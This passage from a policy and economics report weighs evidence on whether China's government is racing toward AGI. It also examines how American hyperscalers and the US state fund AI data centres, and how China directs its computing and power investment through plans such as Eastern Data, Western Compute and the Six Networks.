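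Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) instead calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. If the phrase was in the 2017 plan and meant AGI, Trivium is wrong about the first mention. If it meant general-purpose AI in 2017, it may well mean the same now, unless the success of ChatGPT has changed how officials use it.

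The argument from translation is also weaker than it looks, because Chinese has no other common term for AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence uses the same words in its Chinese name, and its researchers mean human-like intelligence. The planners' choice of verb is probably a better guide to their intent. They want only to "explore" general AI and set no date for it, whereas the State Council set a percentage and a date for the use of AI agents.

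The wording changed between August 2025, when AI Plus left out AGI, and March 2026, when the clause appeared in the five-year plan. But the change came too early to be a response to most of 2026's model advances. The legislature adopted the plan four months before Moonshot released Kimi K3, and officials had been drafting it since at least the previous autumn. Five-year plans are slow to reflect changes in a government's thinking, so if Chinese leaders came to take AGI more seriously later in 2026, the earliest signs would be in speeches, ministry notices and the budgets of state laboratories.

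### The case that Beijing is not racing to AGI

The strongest evidence against a Chinese race to AGI is that the government has not concentrated the country's chips in one or two labs. The United States has many times more AI compute than China, so a Chinese government that saw AGI as a single decisive prize would have good reason to move chips to those labs from ordinary commercial uses. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise compute. AI Plus does call for very large computing clusters and a national compute network, but its stated aim is a compute supply that is cheap, easy to use and "accessible to all", which spreads chips among many users.

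In 2025, The Wire China found no major Chinese investment in an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. It also reported that most of the country's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon. They saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but thought they would probably not be enough to reach it. Their views may have changed since then, because opinions about how soon AGI will arrive can shift quickly when models improve.

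Chinese officials tend to compare AI to earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy. In the party newspaper People's Daily, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, put it alongside the steam engine, electricity and the internet. No country can win outright in a technology like electricity, so a country that sees AI this way has less reason to race. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also concludes that the Five-Year Plan gives priority to practical uses over focusing solely on the best models.

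Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists heard a similar account from a Chinese AI expert at a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025. According to his *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025), the expert said that some people in China are interested in AGI but that the idea does not drive party policy, and described hundreds of small and medium-sized companies competing to sell useful products. This is thin evidence, because Kulacki does not name the expert, who was speaking to foreigners who favour cooperation and may have wanted to reassure them.

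Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University makes the broadest form of the argument in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book on AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his account of what a strong race narrative has to assume, including that AI can speed up AI research and that, beyond some point, the leading country could keep its advantage indefinitely or even widen it. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will at some stage allow a lasting global advantage.

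He disputes that China is competing for such a prize. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Showing who promotes the narrative cannot prove that China isn't racing, because American companies could have promoted it for their own benefit and still be right. His case therefore depends on the Chinese evidence about compute, plans and advisers.

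Much of that evidence comes through the same few people. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in The Wire China, and Transformer's article is based largely on a paper that its author wrote with him. Rendall and colleagues rely on his chapter, and they limit their finding to how China behaves "at any rate in public". Other specialists hold similar views. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, for example, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long judged technologies by how useful they are for its economic, political and social goals. The case is fairly strong, but it has fewer independent sources than articles.

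### The evidence of AGI ambitions

Several Chinese companies openly want to build AGI. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all named it as an aim, and Alibaba's has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. Transformer plays this down on the grounds that Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a small budget limits what a company can do and is weak evidence about its aims. Zhipu's market value has since risen to many times the sum it had raised, so funding may be becoming less of a constraint.

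The state also backs institutes devoted to AGI. The best known is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Zhu Songchun. Zhu doubts that larger language models will ever amount to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, believe that a truly general AI must be able to act in the physical world.

Some analysts at CSET see this work as several state-backed routes to AGI, pursued alongside companies' language models. AI Plus is compatible with their view, since its passage on AI models supports "multi-path technology exploration." The Five-Year Plan's clause names no method, and Transformer takes its cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to one. If CSET's analysts are right, the absence of a giant computing project is weaker evidence against a race to AGI than it seems, because scientists who expect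 AGI to come from robots or brain research do not need every available chip.

The two sides differ mainly on this point. The dominant view in Washington and Silicon Valley is that AGI will come from *scaling*, which means using ever more compute to build ever larger models, so people there look at the number of chips for signs of a race. China could be seeking AGI by other methods and look idle by that measure. But a country that funds several slow lines of research with no deadline is not obviously racing. Many governments fund several approaches to nuclear fusion, and few people would call that a race.

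Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, argues in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, which counts against the comparison with electricity. She expected planners to bet heavily on robots, humanoids and brain-computer interfaces, though her title also mentions "a lot of hype". Chinese leaders may therefore expect more from AI than their official documents suggest, but the bets she lists are on machines that do physical work, which is a different goal from AGI.

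Limits on foreign travel by AI staff, reported by Reuters and cited by Amadori and colleagues, are harder to interpret. Beijing may be guarding knowledge it considers strategically valuable, as both superpowers did with nuclear physicists. It may also want to stop American companies from hiring the staff, or to protect trade secrets in an industry that earns export revenue. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese labs continue to publish open-weight models. The limits are better evidence that Beijing values its AI workers than that it expects them to build AGI first.

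The evidence that China is trying to reach AGI first is therefore strong for a few companies, if commercial ambition counts as trying to be first, and weak for the state. A government order diverting chips from paying customers to an AGI project would be better evidence of a state race, because the state would be accepting a loss to win. A secret programme remains possible, but China is short of chips, so a large one would leave companies with fewer, and their customers and investors would notice.

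### Keeping AGI from others

Some American strategists think the first country to build superintelligence could use it to shut down every other country's AI programme, by threat or force. Amadori and colleagues call this the "dominance doctrine". The advocates they quote are mostly American, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. That fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about where the narrative comes from, though a survey of Chinese-language sources might find a different balance.

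Chinese official texts contain no such plan and instead encourage sharing technology. The 2017 AI development plan lists open-source development as one of its four principles. In AI Plus, the State Council calls AI "an international public good", wants universities to give students credit for open-source work, and promises to help poorer countries build their own capabilities. Xi used similar language at the Politburo session. A government that meant to keep advanced AI to itself would be unlikely to reward open-source work.

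Sharing also serves Chinese interests, so it is weaker evidence of goodwill than the language suggests. China gains influence when developers around the world build on its models, as The Wire China notes. Publishing good models also makes sense for a country that is behind, because it takes customers away from competitors who charge for theirs. The factory version of AI Plus aims for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. Nothing in these documents would prevent Beijing from restricting exports of its best models if they ever moved ahead of American ones.

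Beijing also has little opportunity to deny AGI to anyone now, because China trails in models and depends on foreign chips. Its lack of a denial policy is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it were ahead. Washington, by contrast, already has advanced chips to withhold, and has withheld them from China since 2022.

American policy could still help push China into the race it assumes is already under way. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter title refers to a similar danger. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance and said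 it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

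## Who pays for the American build-out, and what return do they expect?

Private investors pay for almost all of America's AI data centres. Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta spend the most. They financed the first years of the boom mainly from their own profits, but in 2026 they relied much more on lenders and new shareholders. Federal support is worth roughly 5% to 14% of what they spend, depending on how one counts deferred taxes. Their executives usually tell investors that they are building to meet customer demand.

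### How much the four companies spend

The four companies spent just over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion planned in January. The current plan equals more than 2% of American GDP, although some of the money goes to data centres abroad.

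The table also shows free cash flow, the cash a business has left after paying for its capex. These figures come from the companies' October results. The Financial Times collected most of them, and they appear in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Capex, July–September 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
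| Amazon | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Annual capital spending by the hyperscalers is on course to rise about fivefold between 2023 and 2026. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $154 billion for 2023, $241 billion for 2024, $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, though the 2026 figure must be partly a forecast. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* also counts Oracle and finds growth of 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

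These totals are less exact than they look, because each company defines capex differently. Meta (2026) includes the principal it repays on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft's plan for 2026 fell from about $190 billion to $175 billion without any change in what it meant to build. According to *Over $700 Billion for 2026* (2026), the company now assumes its buildings will last 25 years rather than 15, which moved many leases out of the capex figure. About $25 billion of the original $190 billion reflected higher component prices, so some of the growth in spending buys no extra computing power. Microsoft has since cut its plan by another $5 billion because other firms delivered capacity late.

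### Where the money comes from

Until recently, the companies' own businesses covered the cost. Their operating cash flow exceeded their spending on property and equipment by $144 billion in the first nine months of 2025, but by only $1.3 billion in the same months of 2026 (*Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, 2026). Operating cash flow rose by 24% between the two periods, while spending on property and equipment rose by 93%. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in the 2026 period, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks a year earlier. Shareholders are therefore paying for part of the build-out by giving up cash they used to receive.

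The companies have also sold bonds and new shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. In June Alphabet increased its share offerings to $84.75 billion. In October Meta announced a plan to raise $97.5 billion through $25 billion in common stock, about $12.5 billion in convertible preferred shares, and up to $60 billion in shares sold gradually from 2027 (*Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*).

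Bondholders and shareholders take different risks. Alphabet can pay interest to its lenders from search advertising revenue even if AI disappoints, so they mainly depend on the company surviving. Shareholders take the first losses if the data centres earn too little.

Leases and *private credit*, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks or bond markets, keep some of the cost out of the capex figures. Meta owns only 20% of two data-centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are expected to cost $41 billion. Outside investors fund the rest, and Meta will pay rent when the buildings are ready, in 2029 and 2028 respectively. One of Meta's financing deals, with the private lender Blue Owl, was worth $27 billion. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, has a similar deal for chips rather than buildings. The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI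 expansion* (2026) reports that an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy the hardware and lease it to SpaceX for about $40 billion in principal payments.

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing of October 2026 lists $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Alphabet has to pay only if something goes wrong, such as a tenant no longer paying for one of these buildings. The filing also lists $130.5 billion of leases that have not started and $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for items such as chips, servers and electricity. Meta has about $825 billion of commitments. A company that has signed such contracts cannot easily stop building, even if its reasons for building disappear.

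Chip suppliers also invest in their customers. In October Nvidia agreed to put $3 billion into Meta's share sale and AMD $1 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* (2026). Meta had already signed agreements in February worth about $50 billion with Nvidia and $60 billion with AMD, and the AMD deal included warrants for roughly 10% of AMD's shares. Critics call this circular, because a supplier can inflate its sales by financing its customers' purchases. The concern seems small for Meta, since the suppliers' $4 billion is less than 4% of what Meta has agreed to buy from them. It is more serious for companies without Meta's advertising profits, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Nvidia has stakes in all three, and their orders depend much more on investors' money.

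All these arrangements, from bonds to supplier deals, are on commercial terms, with returns in the form of interest, rent, shares or sales. The published terms give no sign that any lender accepted a poor return to beat China.

### What taxpayers contribute

Washington supports the build-out in several ways, only some of which involve direct funding. The most direct is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion in grants for making chips in the United States. In August 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants it had already promised Intel, so this was not new spending. CSIS sees the stake as a sign that Washington prefers to pick winning firms rather than winning sectors.

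The government also buys AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly for drones. Federal loans have mainly gone to energy projects, such as $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft. The loans cost taxpayers little if the borrowers repay.

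The biggest benefit is probably a tax rule, passed in July 2025, that lets companies deduct the full cost of a server from their taxable profit in the first year instead of over six tax years. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that buys $100 of servers pays about $17 less tax in the first year, then $17 more over the next five because it has already used its deductions. The company gains by having the money sooner, which is worth about $2.60 if its money is worth 8% a year.

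A rough estimate of the public share of the 2026 build-out assumes that 65% of the four companies' $730 billion goes on servers and networking equipment, as at Alphabet, and that they deduct all of it at once in the United States. They would then postpone about $80 billion of tax, a delay worth about $12 billion to them. Spreading the CHIPS grants over five years adds $8 billion a year, and the Pentagon's request adds $13 billion. The total is about $33 billion, or just under 5% of the companies' capex. Counting the full $80 billion of postponed tax instead of the $12 billion raises the total to about $101 billion, or 14%.

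Both estimates include some things they shouldn't and leave out others. Many CHIPS grants support chips unrelated to AI, and some of the companies' servers are abroad. Including spending by Oracle, SpaceX and smaller builders would make the public share smaller. The public estimate omits the tax credit for chip factories, which the 2025 law raised from 25% to 35%. It also omits the sales taxes that states such as Virginia and Texas do not collect on data-centre equipment, and any grid costs that utilities pass on to other customers. Including these could add billions a year to the public total, but is unlikely to make the public share larger than the private one.

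If the main motive were commercial, we would expect the public share to be small. The small share is weaker evidence against strategic rivalry, because even a government that feared China would have little reason to pay for data centres that private investors were already building. The tax rule is also weak evidence of motive, since it applies to tractors and machine tools as well as AI servers. Spending that continued after private investors lost interest would be much better evidence of rivalry.

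### What executives tell investors

Executives who mislead investors can face lawsuits and penalties, so earnings calls are more reliable than speeches at policy events. The legal pressure is strongest on reported figures such as revenue. American law gives companies some protection for forecasts if they warn that results may differ, and Alphabet opened its April 2026 call with such a warning.

Alphabet's explanation for its spending has barely changed. On the late-2025 results call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said Alphabet planned to spend $175–185 billion in 2026 to "meet customer demand and capitalise on the growing opportunities ahead of us", according to Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI*. Three months later, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said nearly all the capex supported "the AI opportunities we see across the company" (Alphabet, *2026 Q1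 Earnings Call*, 2026). Pichai's opening remarks on that call covered customers including American Express and Boston Dynamics, and did not mention China. In July, he again credited demand, this time for an 82% rise in cloud revenue (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026).

In October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company's cloud business, AWS, could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. He added that customers who spend on AI also buy more ordinary storage and computing. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence on either Amazon's or Alphabet's October call.

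Meta's spending is the hardest of the four to explain by customer demand, because the company has no cloud business on the scale of the others. Meta says Muse, its AI agent, is very expensive to run now, but forecasts that it will become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and later be "highly profitable". Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, says instead that Meta is spending to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in early 2025, saying the company needed the infrastructure to secure its lead in AI, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. Fear of rivals clearly matters here, but the rivals Reuters names are American companies.

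Each of these American firms worries that another will take its customers, and none wants to be the first to slow down. A company might even accept a poor return for several years to avoid falling behind. This competition can look a lot like a race between countries, but it doesn't meet the definition of strategic rivalry because no state is accepting the loss.

Executives have less reason to bring up Chinese competition than investors have to ask about it, so executives' silence on a call with investors is weaker evidence than a denial would be. Executives also change their arguments for different audiences. Zuckerberg was one of the few to raise the national interest with investors, as he did when responding to DeepSeek.

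### Can the data centres pay for themselves?

Alphabet's accounts give some idea of how much it would have to earn to make a return. Servers and networking equipment make up about 65% of its technical spending, and the company expects them to last six years. The rest goes on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the average building lasts 20 years, capex of $200 billion adds about $25 billion to Alphabet's costs in each of the next six years, before electricity, staff and interest. Spending the same amount the following year would add another $25 billion a year.

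Alphabet's cloud business could carry a cost like that at its current rate of growth. Its revenue rose by 103% in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, and its operating income more than tripled to $11.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). The increase in revenue alone is worth about $62 billion a year. Alphabet also has a $567.7 billion backlog of signed contracts, though not all of it is independent demand, since $16.8 billion comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. The bigger danger is that growth could stop for two years, because depreciation would continue and the servers would be two years older when growth resumed.

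Amazon has less financial room. It spent $51.1 billion on AWS in the third quarter, more than AWS's revenue of roughly $46 billion. In 2025 AWS's capex was just over 75% of its revenue, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* estimated that generative AI was adding $50 billion a quarter to hyperscalers' revenue in mid-2025. That was about half of what they were spending, and only revenue, not profit. But this revenue was growing quickly, and a data centre does not have to repay its cost in the year it opens.

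Investors are divided over the spending. In 2026, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked Alphabet's finance chief how she worked out returns when capex was going from about $90 billion to about $180 billion in a year. After the October results, the four companies lost a combined total of almost $900 billion in market value, more than half of it Alphabet's. Microsoft's shares held steady. Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion, about $5 billion less than analysts expected, and that its Azure cloud revenue had risen by 48%. These reactions suggest that shareholders are investing for profit rather than for national victory.

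Even so, the companies plan to spend more. Ashkenazi expects Alphabet's capex to "increase significantly" in 2027, as TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports, and Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend $1.16 trillion. The bank thinks this would leave them about $163 billion short, which they would have to raise from outside.

### What the DeepSeek shock changed

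Nvidia's shares fell sharply on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Investors seem to have reasoned that if a Chinese company could train a strong model cheaply, American companies would need fewer chips. The hyperscalers did not cut their spending plans, which suggests they disagreed.

None of the four companies cut its spending plans after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Microsoft had announced about $80 billion on 3 January, before the release. Meta announced up to $65 billion on 24 January, three days before the crash in AI stocks, compared with $39.2 billion in 2024. Alphabet announced $75 billion in early February, up from $52.5 billion, and Amazon announced about $100 billion two days later. Alphabet spent about $90 billion in 2025.

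The commercial explanation for this is that people would use more AI if it were cheaper. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made this argument on the day of the crash. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Microsoft rents out computing power, so it has good reason to believe this argument and to make it to worried shareholders.

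Strategic rivalry could also explain why spending rose after the success of China's R1, although two of the four companies had set their plans before the crash and spending was already growing fast. It grew by 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, according to Vanguard. R1 may have contributed to the 2025 increase, but the companies have since emphasised backlogs and capacity shortages when explaining their spending.

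The best evidence on the other side is a remark Zuckerberg made on Meta's earnings call two days after the crash. He said that the world would probably adopt one open-source standard for AI, and that it was important for America's national advantage that the standard be American. He was defending Meta's decision to give its models away, which also had commercial reasons, and he said it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for capital spending. Still, executives rarely mention the national contest to investors, who have little to gain from hearing about it.

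### Stargate

The Stargate Project is the clearest case of a private investment that its backers presented as a national one. Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. OpenAI said that the new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its announcement covered all three motives, promising American leadership in AI, hundreds of thousands of jobs, and a "strategic capability" to protect national security.

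The US government put no money into Stargate. The project's first equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. Trump described China as a competitor and offered to use emergency powers to help the companies build and get electricity. He announced the project one day after DeepSeek released R1 and six days before Nvidia's share price crashed. The companies must have been negotiating for months by then, so the project cannot have been a response to DeepSeek.

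The first site is in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe built it with money from Blue Owl and loans from JPMorgan, and Oracle runs the computers and sells the capacity to OpenAI. The first part was operating by September 2025, when the partners named five more American sites. They said these would bring planned capacity to nearly seven gigawatts and investment to more than $400 billion over three years. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

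The $500 billion was therefore closer to a target than a fund. Each site has its own developer, lenders and tenant, and most of the money depends on OpenAI's ability to pay for the computing power it has ordered. In September 2025 newspapers reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over some five years, when OpenAI's revenue was a small fraction of that. Oracle and its lenders are relying on OpenAI to find enough future customers to pay for it. China matters here mainly as a competitor on price, since cheap Chinese models could leave OpenAI with fewer paying customers.

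Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading labs, though OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their share. Compute outside the leading labs presumably serves uses such as advertising, search and business software, so the wider build-out is not mainly a race to build the best model.

### Can the government afford a slowdown?

Spending on this scale gives the government its own economic reason to protect AI. According to a widely quoted figure, also cited by CSIS, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without investment in information-processing equipment and software. Share prices also depend on AI. Millions of Americans have their pensions in funds that hold shares in these companies, so a fall like October's also affects households that don't use AI.

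The 0.1% figure overstates the dependence. It comes from subtracting one category of spending and assuming that nothing would have replaced it. Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who calculated it, pointed out that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the AI boom, helping other industries grow faster. His very rough guess was that this could have made up about half of the difference. The category also includes ordinary office computers and software. Much of the money pays for chips made in Taiwan, which add to Taiwan's output rather than America's.

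Officials nevertheless used the argument. In November 2025 David Sacks cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and warned that a reversal would risk a recession. This reason for protecting the industry would hold even if China had no AI companies, so it is closer to the infrastructure motive than to rivalry. It can also make a government less willing to regulate, since a rule that slows construction would soon lower reported growth.

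Earlier that month, Sacks had ruled out a federal rescue. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing, but withdrew the idea after criticism. Sacks said that America had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. His answer makes sense for a government that sees AI as a competitive market, and also for one that fears China but thinks it could withstand the loss of a company.

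The US government's response to a crash in AI investment would be better evidence of its motives than anything officials have said. If it were mainly worried about growth, it would support lenders and construction firms, including those whose data centres had only commercial tenants. If it were mainly worried about China, it would keep the most advanced labs and their chips in American hands, and might let the other companies go bankrupt.

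## What drives China's investment in computing centres and power?

The Chinese government has far more control over data centres than the American government does. It picks the regions, owns many of the companies that build and run the centres, and increasingly decides whose chips they use. Officials mostly say they are building for growth and to use spare electricity, and the evidence largely supports them. Rivalry with the United States is clearest in the rules on chips.

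### How the state directs the building

In February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning body, and three other agencies launched a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Compute". Most of China's internet users and technology companies are in the east, where land and electricity cost more. The north and west have open land, cool air, and more wind and solar power than they can use. Moving data through optical fibre is usually cheaper than moving electricity through new high-voltage lines. The planners therefore wanted to send any work that can tolerate a short delay, such as storing records or training models, inland.

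The programme created eight national computing hubs. Four serve large urban regions, including those around Beijing and Shanghai, and four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, which are mostly poorer. The hubs contain ten clusters, and the planners told the clusters to fill at least 65% of their racks on average, which suggests they were already worried about unused capacity. The government has since added three zones where it plans computing and electricity supply together, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The programme began eight months before Washington's broad controls on AI chips, so those controls cannot have prompted it.

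Beijing decides where computing centres should go, and local governments compete to attract them with cheap land, tax relief and discounted power. State telecoms carriers build many of the centres. China Telecom has more than 900 data centres, with a combined power capacity of nearly eight gigawatts, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. The carriers also have a commercial reason to build, because their older businesses are growing slowly. China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services rose 130% in the first half of 2026, to 5.3 billion yuan (about $780 million).

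The state supports chipmaking through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers with money from the finance ministry, state banks and local state companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 round, the only one since the American export controls of 2022, was about as large as the first two together.

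In 2026 the government made computing part of a larger programme, the Six Networks, which also covers water, power grids, telecoms, underground pipes and logistics. Planners expect to spend about 5 trillion yuan on pipes by 2030 and more than 5 trillion on the grid, according to Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026). They expect about 4 trillion yuan for computing. That is roughly 15% of the whole programme, which the brokerage China Securities puts at more than 26 trillion yuan, as The Straits Times' *Six Networks* reports. The plan to spend more on gas, water and heating pipes than on computing suggests that the government is not preoccupied with beating America in AI.

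The timing also fits the infrastructure motive. China's total investment in buildings and equipment fell in 2025, the first annual fall in decades. The Six Networks followed in spring 2026, at the start of a new five-year plan. An NDRC spokesman said the networks would raise investment and steady growth now, and support industry, public services and security later (經濟通's *發改委：「六張網」及低空、AI等基建均能深掘內需潛力，可有效擴投資、穩增長*).

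The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecoms, puts more weight on rivalry. When it published its own five-year plan in September 2026, an official gave fiercer competition between great powers over emerging technologies as the first reason for it, followed by the opportunities created by AI and the industry's own weaknesses (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). Each of the two bodies explained its plan in terms of its own job.

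### The $295 billion plan and the $560 billion plan

Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported in June 2026 that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them and link the country's scattered centres into one network by 2028. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. Government bonds and state investment funds would provide most of the money, and bank loans and private capital would provide the rest.

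Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the discussions were at an early stage and the details could change. About a week earlier, 鉅亨網's *25兆元人民幣規模 中國啟動「六張網」超級基建* (2026) had already reported a total of more than 2 trillion yuan for the computing network. Bloomberg mainly added the quota for Chinese technology and the plan to rely on state debt.

The $560 billion figure comes from the industry ministry's September plan, which calls for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure between 2026 and 2030. China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026) explains that this includes mobile and broadband networks, satellites and computing. The dollar value depends on the exchange rate, and Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) converts the same sum to $534 billion. The rise from $295 billion in June to $560 billion in September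 is not an increase in AI spending, because the June figure comes from a reported draft for state-led data centres and the September figure is a published target for a whole industry.

| Sum for 2026–30 | What it covers | Who gave the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | A state-led network of data centres, without the spending of Alibaba and Tencent | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg, June 2026 | Draft |
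| 3.8 trillion yuan (about $560 billion) | All information infrastructure, including 5G, 6G, broadband, satellites and computing | Industry ministry, September 2026 | Official target |
| 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) | New direct investment in computing networks, mostly by companies | NDRC spokesman, July 2026 | Official forecast |
| More than 5 trillion yuan (about $735 billion) | The power grid | NDRC, May 2026 | Official forecast |

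These sums overlap, so adding them would count some spending twice. The NDRC expects more investment in computing alone than the ministry expects in all information infrastructure, most likely because they count different companies. The ministry regulates carriers and data-centre operators, while the NDRC may also include the servers that cloud companies buy for themselves. Bloomberg's larger figure, at least $735 billion for data centres and the power grid together, looks too low because officials expect to spend about that much on the grid alone.

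The NDRC's forecast is the best guide to total Chinese spending on computing because it comes from a named official and includes spending by private companies. The official added that computing "relies mainly on enterprise investment" (Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026)). Some of those enterprises are state carriers, so private investors may not pay for most of it. In early November, officials were still writing the supporting policies and listing projects for the Six Networks, according to National Business Daily (2026).

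### What the private companies spend

Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade. Tencent's capital spending was about 77 billion yuan in 2024. ByteDance is unlisted and publishes little, but the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that it planned to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026. These figures total roughly 360 billion yuan a year, or $54 billion. The state-led draft plan would average 400 billion yuan a year, so private and state spending look about equal.

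The two sums total about 760 billion yuan a year, close to the 800 billion implied by the NDRC's forecast. The match is partly a coincidence, because the company figures come from different years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that 380 billion yuan may not be enough.

The companies give much the same reasons as their American counterparts. Wu told investors in November 2025 that Alibaba could not install servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders. Tencent spent less than it had planned in 2025, and its managers blamed the supply of AI chips, which suggests that weak demand was not the cause.

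Politics may have influenced when Alibaba announced its budget. The announcement came a week after Xi Jinping met the company's founder, Jack Ma, and other entrepreneurs, which many investors took as a sign that Beijing was ending its long crackdown on technology firms. But DeepSeek's success a month earlier had raised demand for AI services in China, so Alibaba could have announced the budget that week for purely commercial reasons.

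State support may also make it harder for Chinese companies to raise money. Support usually goes to a whole sector, which increases competition and reduces profits, and investors cannot tell how long it will last. CSIS found that 34% of supported industries receive support for only one year. In January 2026, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi had a combined market value of $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla's. American technology companies can therefore raise much larger sums by selling a small stake.

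### Ulanqab and China's spare electricity

China generated 9.5 million gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States. In mid-2025 it had about 3.6 terawatts of generating capacity, and demand that summer peaked at a record of about 1.5 terawatts. Wind and solar made up nearly half of that capacity, and they do not always produce when people need them. The remaining capacity exceeded peak demand by about 30%. The surplus is largely wind and solar power produced in places with too few customers, at hours when demand is low.

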